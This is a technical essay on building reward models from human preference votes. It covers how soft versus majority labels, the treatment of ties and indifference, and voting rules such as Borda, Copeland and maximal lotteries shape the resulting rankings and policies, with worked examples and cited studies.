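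The researchers' own method beats both, but its results are weak evidence about which label is better because it uses extra information. It predicts an average score and a spread for each response, and votes alone cannot determine the scale of these numbers. For example, a score gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 predicts the same 60% preference as a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. To set the scale, the method adds a rough grade (low, middle or high) for every response, from another reward model or a language model. With these grades, the RewardBench accuracy of the 8B model trained on MultiPref rose from 72.6% to as much as 83.1%. One of the graders, a Skywork reward model, scores 93.1% on that test by itself, so some of the gain probably comes from imitating a more accurate model.

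### Labels drawn afresh on each pass

*Same Target, Different Basins* compares soft labels with labels drawn from the raters' votes at the start of every pass through the training data. The researchers trained an image classifier to sort small photographs into ten classes, using CIFAR-10H, which provides the distribution of human labels for 10,000 images. They trained it for 200 passes and repeated the main comparison ten times. The study used no preference data or language models.

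Fresh draws and soft labels have the same expected loss, and with the full set of votes they gave almost the same result. The loss against the human distribution was 0.505 with fresh draws and 0.510 with soft labels, compared with 0.728 with majority labels. Accuracy was also slightly lower with majority labels, at 85.7% compared with about 87% for the other two.

When the researchers kept only 5 to 50 votes per image, fresh draws did somewhat better than soft labels at every number of votes. With five votes, the loss was 0.560 for fresh draws and 0.586 for soft labels. The gain was larger for images where the few votes misrepresented the full distribution, perhaps because a soft label trains the model towards the same wrong share at every step. However, each setting had only five runs, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

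The loss rose as each drawn label was kept for longer, from 0.503 with a new draw on every pass to 0.546 when the label was kept for 5 passes, 0.605 for 10 and 0.669 for 50. This supports the earlier advice to redraw, although redrawing matters little for reward models that train for only one or two passes.

The nearest equivalent for preference pairs is the experiment by Liu, Pan and colleagues, who used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained small models on its exact probabilities, as well as on the coarser labels described earlier. Training on the exact probabilities raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 5 percentage points compared with training on 0-or-1 labels drawn from them. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gain was half a percentage point or less.

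A builder would need an unlimited number of raters to get exact probabilities, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what four or five raters could produce. Both versions also used the same number of pairs, but a builder with a fixed budget would have to label fewer pairs to get better labels.

### What the measures reward

Suppose one model learns B's share among the raters who made a choice in the example and predicts B with 60% probability, while another learns from majority labels and predicts B with 95%. The test label determines which model looks better.

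| Test label | Measure | Model that predicts 60% | Model that predicts 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label (B) | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Majority label (B) | Loss | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| One chooser drawn at random | Expected accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| One chooser drawn at random | Expected loss | 0.67 | 1.23 |

Both models rank B first on this pair, so their accuracy is the same. The confident model has the lower loss if the test uses majority labels, and the cautious one does if it uses individual judgements. Checking the common view that soft labels improve calibration (the match between predicted chances and actual frequencies) therefore requires a test that preserves disagreement. RewardBench gives every pair one right answer. Soft labels still mostly did well there, probably because the models made many mistakes, and a cautious mistake is penalised less than a confident one.

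Over many pairs, accuracy against majority labels can favour majority training by construction. In the earlier example of two reward models, all raters prefer the plain response on a fifth of the pairs, and a narrow majority prefers the ornate one on the rest. If a reward model cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart, soft labels train it to prefer the plain style, because they average 52% for that style. Majority labels train it to prefer the ornate style, which they favour on 80% of pairs. The majority-trained model is then 80% accurate on majority labels, compared with 20% for the soft-label model, but it is slightly less accurate on individual raters' labels.

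The real differences are much smaller than those in the constructed example, and majority training does not always lose on such a test. When Zhang and colleagues scored their models against individual labels, majority training was still slightly ahead, by 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

AI judges add another bias. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge using a widely used prompt picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed, about as often as on pairs where raters agreed on a preference (73.1%). It also picked a winner on 42.6% of the pairs that raters agreed were ties. A developer who relies on such a judge will reward models for taking a side on questions where people are divided.

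Halpern and colleagues measure the squared distance between predicted and observed vote shares instead of accuracy, because they are not trying to predict the majority. However, a small panel gives a noisy share. If 60% of a population prefers B, the share in a panel of four has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06, so even a perfect model would appear to have an error of 0.06. The same amount is added to every model's error, so it doesn't change their order on average, but it can hide small differences between them.

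The treatment of ties makes a small difference. In the example, a model trained on the choosers' share predicts 60% for B and one trained with the half-vote rule predicts 53.75%, a squared difference of only 0.004. Each model is perfectly calibrated if its test labels treat ties the same way as its training labels. Calibration can therefore be used to check whether a model has learnt its labels, but not to decide which treatment of ties is right.

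### The missing experiment on indifference

The studies handle ties in very different ways, and none of them includes abstentions as a separate answer in training.

| Study | Ties in training | What the study varies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No term in the Bradley–Terry loss; a separate band in their own model | Majority or individual labels |
| Halpern and colleagues | Left out of MultiPref | Number of reward models |
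| *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* | Half a vote for each response; pairs at exactly 50% left out | Soft or majority labels |
| *Same Target, Different Basins* | None, since every vote names one class | Soft, fresh or majority labels; votes per image |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues | Simulated, with a label of 0.5 | Precision of the labels; share of tied pairs |

The variance-aware study counts a tie as half a vote for each response, which merges indifference with disagreement. If one of four raters picks B and the other three report ties, B's share is 62.5%, the same as if two pick B, one picks A and one reports a tie. Both panels produce the same soft label and the same majority label, so comparing soft and majority labels cannot reveal any difference between the panels.

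The same rule removes the pairs with the most indifference, including any that all four raters call a tie. If panels of four were drawn from the 80 raters in the example who gave a judgement, about 32% would show equal support for both options, and the rule would remove those pairs.

Liu, Pan and colleagues come closest to the missing test by varying the share of tied pairs from none to all. But a program assigned those ties to whole pairs, so the experiment did not vary how many people are indifferent about a given pair. The total number of pairs was also fixed, so each added tie replaced a pair with a winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues added ties to a fixed set of clear pairs, with and without an explicit tie probability, but those ties came from automatic scores rather than from people.

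A better experiment would change the number of indifferent raters and keep everything else the same:

1. Ask eight people to judge each of 10,000 pairs, with separate buttons for A, B, a tie and "can't tell".
2. Make three versions of the dataset by deleting none, half or all of the ties, while keeping every vote for A or B.
3. Train the same model on each version with majority labels, the choosers' share, half-votes and one randomly drawn rater.
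4. Test the models on 500 new pairs with 40 raters each. After answering freely, these raters would also make a forced choice and report how much they would mind getting the other response.

Deleting ties doesn't change the majority label or the choosers' share, provided the builder drops pairs with no choosers from all three versions. Any change in the half-vote models must come from the ties or from chance, and repeated training runs can measure the variation due to chance. In the running example, the half-vote gap would grow from 0.150 with all 50 ties to 0.219 with 25 ties and 0.405 with none. The forced choices would show which gap best predicts how indifferent raters choose when they have to, and the last question would show whether they care.

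A similar comparison could measure the effect of abstention. Researchers would follow up with the raters who answered "can't tell", as suggested earlier, then train one model with their new answers and one without. If the two models differ, the raters who abstained were different from those who chose.

The whole design needs about 100,000 judgements, not counting the follow-up questions. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per judgement used earlier, that would cost $10,000 to $70,000. A cheaper pilot could delete ties from MultiPref, where most raters reported a tie on 141 of the 500 test pairs used by Zhang and colleagues. The pilot could show how much the ties change a trained model, but with only four raters per pair and no follow-up questions, it couldn't show which version serves the indifferent raters better.

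## Ranking several responses from pairwise labels

OpenAI's labellers ranked several responses to each InstructGPT prompt, and a trained policy can choose among far more. When there are more than two responses, the labels on separate pairs have to be combined into a single ranking. Majority labels and soft labels can produce different rankings even when they agree on the better response in every pair.

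Suppose 100 new raters judge three responses, A, B and C:

- 30 prefer A to B and B to C.
- 20 prefer B to C and C to A.
- 50 are indifferent between all three.

| Pair | Votes | Ties | Shares with half-votes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 for A, 20 for B | 50 | A 55%, B 45% | A |
| A and C | 30 for A, 20 for C | 50 | A 55%, C 45% | A |
| B and C | 50 for B, 0 for C | 50 | B 75%, C 25% | B |

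A beats both B and C by majority, but B has the highest total share, at 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20, compared with 1.10 for A and 0.70 for C.

### Soft labels and the Borda rule

The Borda rule ranks responses by these totals (or by their averages, which give the same order). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled labels gives the same ranking if the dataset compares every pair equally often and each response has its own free score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

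The proof is short. Let μ(i, j) be the share of raters who prefer i to j, plus half the share who are indifferent. Training minimises

loss = −Σ μ(i, j) log σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The slope of this loss with respect to r(i) is the sum over j of σ(r(i) − r(j)) − μ(i, j). At the minimum every such slope is zero, so for each response

Σ μ(i, j) = Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)).

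The left side is the response's total share of the votes, and the right side is the total that the fitted scores predict. Adding one half to both sides, as if the response had tied with itself, makes the right side the same function of r(i) for every response. This function increases with r(i), so a response with a larger total has a higher score.

Half-votes fit naturally into this rule. When voters rank candidates, tied candidates usually receive the average of the points for the places they share, as in *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026).

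In the example, B's fitted score is 0.138 higher than A's. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives B 80% of the time and A 20%. Dropping the ties raises B's lead to 0.305 and its share of answers to about 95%. Dropping them cannot change the order here, because each pair has 50 ties, so counting ties as half-votes shrinks every lead by the same factor.

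### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

With majority labels, μ(i, j) is 1 if i beats j and 0 if it loses. The total on the left side of the equation is then the number of majority wins, and by the same proof training follows the Copeland rule, as Xiao and colleagues found. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. B's 50–0 win over C and A's 30–20 win over B each count as one win.

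When the majorities put the responses in a clean order, as here, no finite set of scores fits best, just as with any single hard label. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues adds a small penalty on large scores, which gives a unique solution and keeps the order. A pair with equal support on both sides should be labeled 0.5. Dropping it would leave some responses with fewer comparisons than others, and the proof would no longer apply.

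Labels from single raters can lead to either ranking. If the builder draws one chooser separately for each pair, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, each response wins once, so training gives all three the same score. If one rater judges all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%. Over many prompts with similar responses, though, a reward model averages these labels, and its ranking approaches the Borda ranking.

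### The influence of a third response

Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45 under either kind of label. Adding C puts B first under the Borda rule, even though A and B both beat C and no rater with a preference ranks C first. Critics of the Borda rule consider this a serious fault because they think the choice between two responses should not depend on a third that nobody would choose.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a language model. They simulated a population in which 40% prefer red, then green, then blue, and 60% prefer blue, then red, then green. They trained Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons from this population. With only red and blue available, ordinary RLHF taught the model to answer "blue" nearly every time, but when green was added, the model learned to answer "red"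 nearly every time. The experiment confirms the theory under ideal conditions, with three one-word answers and pairs sampled equally often, but it doesn't show how often real datasets produce such reversals.

The Borda rule also has a reasonable defence. In the example of the 100 raters, 20 people put A last and nobody puts B last, so B is the better compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability, and repeat the classic complaint that it therefore rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a response's Borda score more exactly, as the average over raters of its percentile among all the responses compared. The distance between A and B in a rater's order, which is larger when C falls between them, thus serves as a rough measure of how strongly the rater prefers one to the other.

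But the measure depends on which other responses the builder generated. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average welfare even when, in every pair, the majority picks the response with higher average welfare. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If 11 of A's 30 supporters falsely reported that they prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 1.09 and A would come first.

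### When ties decide the winner

In the example so far, every pair has the same number of ties. When the numbers differ, the treatment of ties can change which response comes first. Suppose that, of another 100 raters,

- 9 prefer A to both B and C, and are indifferent between those two;
- 5 prefer B to C and C to A;
- 86 are indifferent between all three.

A beats both B and C by 9 to 5, with 86 ties on each pair. B beats C by 5 to 0, with 95 ties. Majority labels put A first whether or not the builder keeps the ties. With soft labels, the winner depends on how the builder enters them.

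| Treatment of ties | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | First | Lead of first over second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a vote for each response | 1.04 | 1.005 | 0.955 | A | 0.047 |
| Shares among choosers, each pair weighted equally | 1.286 | 1.357 | 0.357 | B | 0.110 |
| Ties dropped, remaining votes pooled | – | – | – | A | 0.162 |

At β = 0.1, these leads make the policy favour A over B by 1.6 to 1, B over A by 3 to 1, and A over B by 5 to 1.

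*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes several ways to measure the strength of a pairwise win in an election, including the margin between the two counts and their ratio. By margin, B's 5-to-0 win over C is only slightly stronger than A's 9-to-5 win over B, 5 against 4. By ratio, 5 to 0 is as strong as a win can be, while 9 to 5 is only 1.8. Half-vote totals depend on margins, because each response's total is a constant plus the sum of its margins divided by twice the number of raters, while shares among choosers depend only on the ratio.

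The last row of the table shows the result of deleting the tied judgements and training on the rest. The pairs with A then have 14 votes each, and the pair of B and C has only 5, so B's unanimous win over C has less influence. Pooling the choosers' votes gave the same best gap as first turning them into a share when there were two responses, but with three responses the choice between these methods determines the winner.

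Tie models also behave differently with several pairs. On a single pair, Davidson's model with a freely fitted tie parameter gives the same gap as dropping the ties. When several pairs share one tie parameter, each response's wins plus half its ties equal the total that the fitted model predicts. So if every pair has the same number of judgements, including ties, Davidson's model ranks responses exactly as half-votes do, and it puts A first here.

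I would trust the half-vote ranking more than the equally weighted one here, because equal weighting gives five people's votes on B and C as much influence as fourteen people's votes on each of the other pairs. A builder who thinks indifferent raters should have no say can still drop the ties, but should probably pool the votes afterwards.

### Majority cycles

Majority preferences do not always produce a ranking. If a third of raters rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No response beats all the others, so there is no Condorcet winner, and Bradley–Terry training gives all three the same score.

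Indifference can produce a cycle with even less disagreement. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population in which each person has a preference on only one pair. Suppose 20 raters prefer B to A, 40 prefer A to C, 40 prefer C to B, and each rater is indifferent on the other two pairs. B then beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. Dropping the ties leaves unanimous labels on all three pairs, but no set of scores can satisfy all of them.

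Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about how preferences vary, any three responses have at least some fixed chance of forming a cycle. A larger set can be split into separate groups of three, each with at least that chance, so a cycle somewhere is almost certain once the set is large enough. If three raters rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. With nine responses it is at least 16%, and with thirty at least 44%.

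Real raters agree much more than random ones, especially about bad answers, so these figures probably overstate the problem. A cycle also does little harm if some other response beats every response in it.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

When responses beat each other in a cycle and each wins once, counting wins cannot rank them. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Copeland rule, which selects the response that beats the most others, often leaves several winners. It proposes picking a response at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

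Voting theorists call the result a maximal lottery. It starts from the margin matrix, which lists for every pair

M(i, j) = raters who prefer i to j − raters who prefer j to i.

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that its expected margin is at least zero against every response, and therefore against every other lottery. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins in the last example are 20 between A and B, 40 between A and C, and 40 between B and C, so the lottery gives A 40%, B 40% and C 20%. Against a policy that always answers A, the lottery gains 0.4 × 20 from B and loses 0.2 × 40 from C, so its expected margin is zero.

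A reward model fitted to the same raters' labels gives a different result. With half-votes, the Borda totals are 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts from equal probabilities would give A 75% of the time, C 20% and B 5%, and at β = 0.01 it would almost always give A. Munos and colleagues add that when the three groups are nearly equal in size, a tiny change in their sizes can change which response the reward model ranks first, while the lottery's probabilities change only slightly.

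Ties do not affect the margin matrix because margins count only strict preferences, as *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) notes. Adding a thousand raters who are indifferent between all the responses would not change the lottery. But if the builder replaces the margins with shares among choosers, every win in this cycle becomes 100%, and the lottery gives each response a probability of one third.

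Maura-Rivero and colleagues show how to put ties into the training objective. The policy's reward is the share of people who prefer its response to an opponent's, plus half the share who are indifferent. Without that half, a tie would count as a loss, even when both policies give the same response. In the original example, where B beats A by 18 to 12, the trained policy would then choose A 60% of the time. They also prove that forced choices lead to the correct lottery if indifferent raters pick either response with equal probability. They recommend showing the responses in random order to remove any bias towards the first position. Other habits could still change the result. In the first example of this section, B would win if at least 31 of the 50 indifferent raters picked it over A.

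Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to language models:

1. Train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. It needs no Bradley–Terry assumption, so it can represent a cycle.
2. Have the policy and an opponent each answer the same prompt.
3. Reward the policy according to the predicted chance that people prefer its answer, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
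4. Update the opponent and repeat.

The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. Without the penalty, the equilibrium for a single prompt is the maximal lottery. Munos and colleagues recommend a version in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large, a language model, as the judge. The best version beat ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time, but a version whose opponent stayed closer to the starting model won only 28.4%. They say the comparison is not entirely fair, because the two methods learn from different kinds of model, and that they did not aim to prove either one superior. In the colour experiment, the model trained with the method based on maximal lotteries kept answering "blue" after green became available. When the simulated preferences formed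 a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the model trained with ordinary RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

Training against an opponent is harder than maximising a fixed score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) warns that the final policy needs careful, conservative updates to stabilise. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the standard iterative method can explore too little, and that the resulting loss in performance may grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. They propose a version that explores deliberately and avoids this exponential growth.

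Maximal lotteries have the best worst-case guarantee on welfare among methods that use anonymous comparisons. However, they protect minorities less than their name suggests, because they randomise only when no response beats all the others. With two responses, a maximal lottery is majority rule. In the example with 86 indifferent raters, A wins both its comparisons by 9 to 5, so the lottery always selects A.

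### Losses built from voting rules

A developer who wants a different voting rule can also keep the reward model and change the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two such losses. Both work on individual votes, so the developer doesn't need several judgements on each pair to find the majority.

One of them imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. In the first example, the order A, B, C contradicts 40 votes and the order B, A, C contradicts 50, so A comes first. An and colleagues replace the count of contradictions with a smooth version, as Aouad and colleagues do in the sign estimator. With d as the score of the first response minus that of the second, and y as 1 if the rater prefers the first and −1 otherwise,

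loss = σ(−y d / τ).

As τ shrinks, this approaches 1 for a contradicted vote and 0 for any other.

The other loss is meant to imitate the Copeland rule:

loss = −y tanh[k(σ(d / τ) − ½)] + (λ/2) d².

Once a response is clearly ahead, increasing its lead has little effect on the first term. The second term stops the scores from growing without limit.

An and colleagues tested both losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options. They fitted a free score for each option and did not use a language model. The Kemeny loss produced rankings much closer to the true Kemeny order than ordinary training did. The Copeland loss reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, but was sensitive when they were nearly tied.

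An and colleagues prove that the Copeland loss gets the direction right on a single pair, which ordinary training also does, but they do not prove that its fitted scores rank three or more responses by majority wins, as the Copeland rule does. In the first example, a large λ keeps the scores so close together that the curve is almost straight. The ranking then follows the sum of the margins, which puts B first, as the Borda rule does. A very small λ lets the curve act as a step, so the loss in effect counts contradicted votes, which puts A first. The penalty strength λ can therefore determine which voting rule the developer is using.

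Neither the Kemeny loss nor the Copeland loss has a label for ties. If a developer enters a tie as half a vote each way, the two halves of the Kemeny loss add up to a constant, so the tie has no effect on training. In the Copeland loss, the voting terms cancel and only the penalty remains, which pulls the scores together. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that developers could blend rules by taking weighted sums of losses. This would also blend the losses' different treatments of indifference.

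### Missing pairs, near-duplicates and limited models

The Borda and Copeland results assume that the dataset compares every pair equally often, which real datasets rarely do. In the first example, ordinary training ranks A first if B and C are compared less than a third as often as each of the other pairs. This holds with half-votes and with shares among choosers. The raters' preferences are unchanged, but fewer of the comparisons reflect B's large lead over C. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model is less affected, since its ideal prediction for a pair does not depend on how often other pairs appear. With limited data, the model can still be inaccurate on pairs that resemble few in its training data.

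Some comparisons may be missing altogether. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the estimated scores become unstable when few comparisons link the items. If raters compare A only with B and C only with D, the votes contain no information about whether A is better than C. Many public datasets have just two responses per prompt, so a reward model can rank a third response only by how it resembles responses to other prompts.

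Near-duplicates can change the ranking even when the comparisons are complete. Suppose the builder adds three rewordings of B to the first example, and all raters are indifferent between the four versions. Each version of B now has a total of 2.70, while A has 2.75, so A comes first. The rewordings put B behind A because each version of B ties with the other three, whereas A gets 55% against all four. Language models often produce several versions of one answer, so the ranking can depend on how many of them the builder sampled.

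*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. If the four versions of B share the weight of one response, B comes first again. In a test with neural networks, adding near-duplicates changed the results of ordinary training significantly more than those of the weighted method. The builder still has to decide how to measure similarity, and two answers with nearly the same wording can differ on a crucial fact. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding even a very close imitation can change them.

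The proofs also give every response its own score, whereas a real reward model computes scores from features that many responses share. If length were the only feature and the score rose or fell steadily with it, the model could never rank a medium-length answer above both a short and a long one. Halpern and colleagues describe a more troubling result for models that add up weighted features. Under a broad class of losses, including the usual one, the trained model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the unanimous pair may have too little influence on it. Later work extends the result to some richer models.

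*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes a rule that avoids this failure, a version of the Copeland rule that must respect unanimous preferences. The rule needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the pairs on which everyone agrees, rather than complete rankings, and a builder could estimate both from a sample of raters. Indifference makes that list harder to draw up. In the first example, 50 raters prefer B to C, nobody prefers C to B, and 50 see no difference, so the builder must decide whether the preference for B counts as unanimous.

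## When each rater ranks several responses with ties or gaps

Raters can also rank several responses at once, as OpenAI's labellers did with four to nine responses to each InstructGPT prompt. This reduces reading, because a rater who ranks four responses reads four texts and can order six pairs, whereas comparing the six pairs separately means reading twelve texts.

A ballot is one rater's ranking of several responses. A ballot that places every response but allows ties is a weak order, and one that leaves some responses out is a partial ranking. Ties and gaps are ambiguous even with two responses, but with more they also affect how much weight each rater has and can bias the fitted scores.

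### Splitting a ballot into pairs

Reward models usually learn from pairs, so the builder has to split each rater's ranking into pairs. A ranking of k responses without ties yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. A tie among g responses removes g(g − 1)/2 of them. If a rater puts D first, A and B level, and C last, the ranking yields five of the six possible pairs: D over A, D over B, D over C, A over C, and B over C.

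| Ballot on four responses | Strict pairs | Weight compared with a ballot without ties |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 6 | 100% |
| D, then A and B level, then C | 5 | 83% |
| A and D level, then B and C level | 4 | 67% |
| D, then A, B and C level | 3 | 50% |
| All four level | 0 | 0% |

Dropping ties and summing the loss over the remaining pairs gives raters who report more ties less influence on training. Dividing each ballot's loss by its number of strict pairs gives every ballot with a preference the same total weight, but it also makes each pair count more on ballots with more ties. For example, a rater who ties A, B and C and places D above them has three strict pairs weighted 1/3 each, while a rater who ranks all four has six pairs weighted 1/6 each. The first rater's preference between D and A counts twice as much as the second's, only because the first rater saw no difference between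 A, B and C.

Labelling the tied pairs 0.5 avoids this, since every ballot then has six pairs of equal weight, but it also treats every tie as evidence that two scores are close. A builder who disagrees with that interpretation can reasonably accept the lower total weight, because each pair where the rater has a preference still counts fully.

The loss must correct for the length of the list, because otherwise a prompt with nine ranked responses has six times the weight of a prompt with four. OpenAI's published loss for InstructGPT does this by dividing by the number of possible pairs.

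A gap in a ranking can mean two things, which Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) distinguish in *Modelling rankings in R*. Suppose a rater ranks A above B and leaves out C and D. In a subset ranking, the rater compared only A and B, so the ballot contains one pair. In a top-two ranking, the rater picked the best two of four, so A and B also both beat C and D, and the ballot contains five pairs. Most of the software that Turner and colleagues reviewed supports only one of these types, and using the wrong software for this ballot will either lose four pairs or invent four. The interface should record why a response is missing, because a rater who skips a response they can't follow has not ranked it last.

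Splitting rankings into pairs also discards information about which preferences go together. If half the raters rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, they divide 50–50 on every pair. Raters spread evenly over all six possible orders would do the same, but in the first case nobody puts B first. According to *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026), pairs are enough to compute some measures of disagreement, but others, such as the variance of an item's rank, require information about sets of three.

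### A model for whole rankings

The Plackett–Luce model is the counterpart of Bradley–Terry for rankings. It describes a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response on the list, then the best of the rest, and so on. Writing a, b and c for exp(r(A)), exp(r(B)) and exp(r(C)),

P(A, then B, then C) = a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c).

If a is 4, b is 2 and c is 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. On a longer list, A still ranks above B with probability 4/6, whatever the other responses are.

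*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) gives the formulas for ballots with gaps. Suppose the example also includes a response D with a worth of 1. If the rater compared only A and B, the ballot "A, then B" has a probability of 4/6, or 67%. If A and B are the rater's top two out of four, the probability is 4/8 × 2/4, or 25%. Only the top-two formula includes the worths of C and D, so only that interpretation lowers their scores.

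The plain model gives ties a probability of zero. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend Davidson's tie model so that several responses can come out on top together at any stage. With three responses left, there are seven possible outcomes, and their probabilities are proportional to

- a, b and c for a single winner;
- δ₂√(ab), δ₂√(ac) and δ₂√(bc) for a two-way tie;
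- δ₃∛(abc) for a three-way tie.

The parameters δ₂ and δ₃ set how common ties are. For the ballot that ranks D first, A and B tied for second, and C last, the model multiplies the chance that D wins alone among all four by the chance that A and B tie for first among the remaining three.

When the scores are fitted, a two-way tie counts as half a win for each response and a three-way tie as a third. Firth and colleagues show that if raters judge every set of three responses equally often, choosing the best from each, the scores rank the responses by these totals, so the half-vote rule also works for longer lists. However, the number of possible outcomes at a single stage grows quickly, from 15 with four responses to 511 with nine. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) offers a generalised Plackett–Luce model with fewer parameters.

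Some software instead treats a tie as a strict order that the rater could not report precisely, and adds up the probabilities of all the strict orders that fit the ballot. Turner and colleagues point out that this is unsuitable where a tie is a real outcome, such as when two teams score the same number of goals. With only two responses, the probabilities of the two orders add up to 1, so the tie has no effect on the scores.

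### Bias from careless splitting

If the Plackett–Luce model is correct and every rater ranks the whole list, splitting each ballot into all its pairs gives the right scores once there are enough ballots. If some ballots are incomplete, the scores can be wrong. The table shows the odds that a builder would infer from unlimited ballots on A, B and C, whose worths are 4, 2 and 1.

| Pair | True odds | Raters name only the best | Raters name only the worst | Builder keeps only first against last |
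|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| B over C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| A over C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 8.0 |

When a rater names only the worst of three responses, the other two are tied for first, so the dataset includes a comparison of A and B only when one of them comes last. B is 2.7 times as likely as A to come last, although A beats B only twice as often as B beats A. The dataset therefore overstates how often A beats B, and collecting more ballots would not remove this error.

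Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain the known correction. The builder finds the separators, which are responses the rater placed either above or below each of the others, and keeps only the pairs between a separator and the responses below it. All of a separator's pairs get equal weight. In the ballot with D first, A and B tied, and C last, this keeps D's three wins and drops A over C and B over C. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, prove a matching result for full rankings. For each position, the builder must keep either all of its comparisons with later positions or none of them, which rules out keeping only the comparison between the first and last responses.

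The correction discards valid answers, since a ballot that names only the worst response yields no pairs. With short lists, it is probably better to add up the probabilities of the strict orders that fit each ballot than to split the ballot into pairs. A two-way tie has two such orders and a five-way tie has 120, so this takes little computation unless the ties are large.

Khetan and Oh also assume that the builder fixes the form of the ballot in advance, such as by asking for the best response and then an unordered group of three. When raters decide where to report ties, the ties depend on the responses, and the guarantee no longer applies. Even without bias, the pairs from one ballot are not independent, and *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) notes that splitting the ballot into pairs loses this dependence. Six pairs from one rater are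 therefore weaker evidence about a population than six pairs from six raters.

### Drawing one rater's whole ranking

A builder who wants random-rater labels can draw one rater per prompt and use that rater's whole ballot. The resulting labels cannot form a cycle, because they all come from one order. Drawing a new rater for each pair can produce a cycle, as it did 24% of the time in the first example with three responses. With four responses and raters evenly split on every pair, 40 of the 64 possible sets of labels contain a cycle.

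If the ballots have no ties, both procedures give a reward model the same labels on average. The difference matters more when the builder needs a usable ranking for each prompt. A whole ballot provides one, but it reflects a single person's taste.

When the ballot has ties, the builder can have a second random rater break them, as in random serial dictatorship. Suppose the first rater puts D first, A and B level, and C last, and the second ranks C, B, A, D. The second ballot only decides between A and B, so the result is D, B, A, C. If ties remain, the builder draws a third rater, and so on. Each pair is thus decided by the first rater drawn who has a preference on it. Over many draws, the pair's labels therefore follow the split among raters who have a preference, as they did when the builder redrew raters for a single pair.

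Gaps are harder than ties to leave to the next rater. Suppose the first rater ranks A above B without judging C, and the second ranks B first, then C, then A. The second rater's ranking puts C below B and above A, but the first rater has already put A above B. No ranking satisfies all three comparisons. The builder could use only raters who ranked every response, or override the second rater's placement of C.

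### Differences too small to notice

A weak order requires ties to be transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) argued that indifference need not be transitive. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before, from one lump up to five. Nobody could taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but a person who likes one lump would prefer the first cup to the last.

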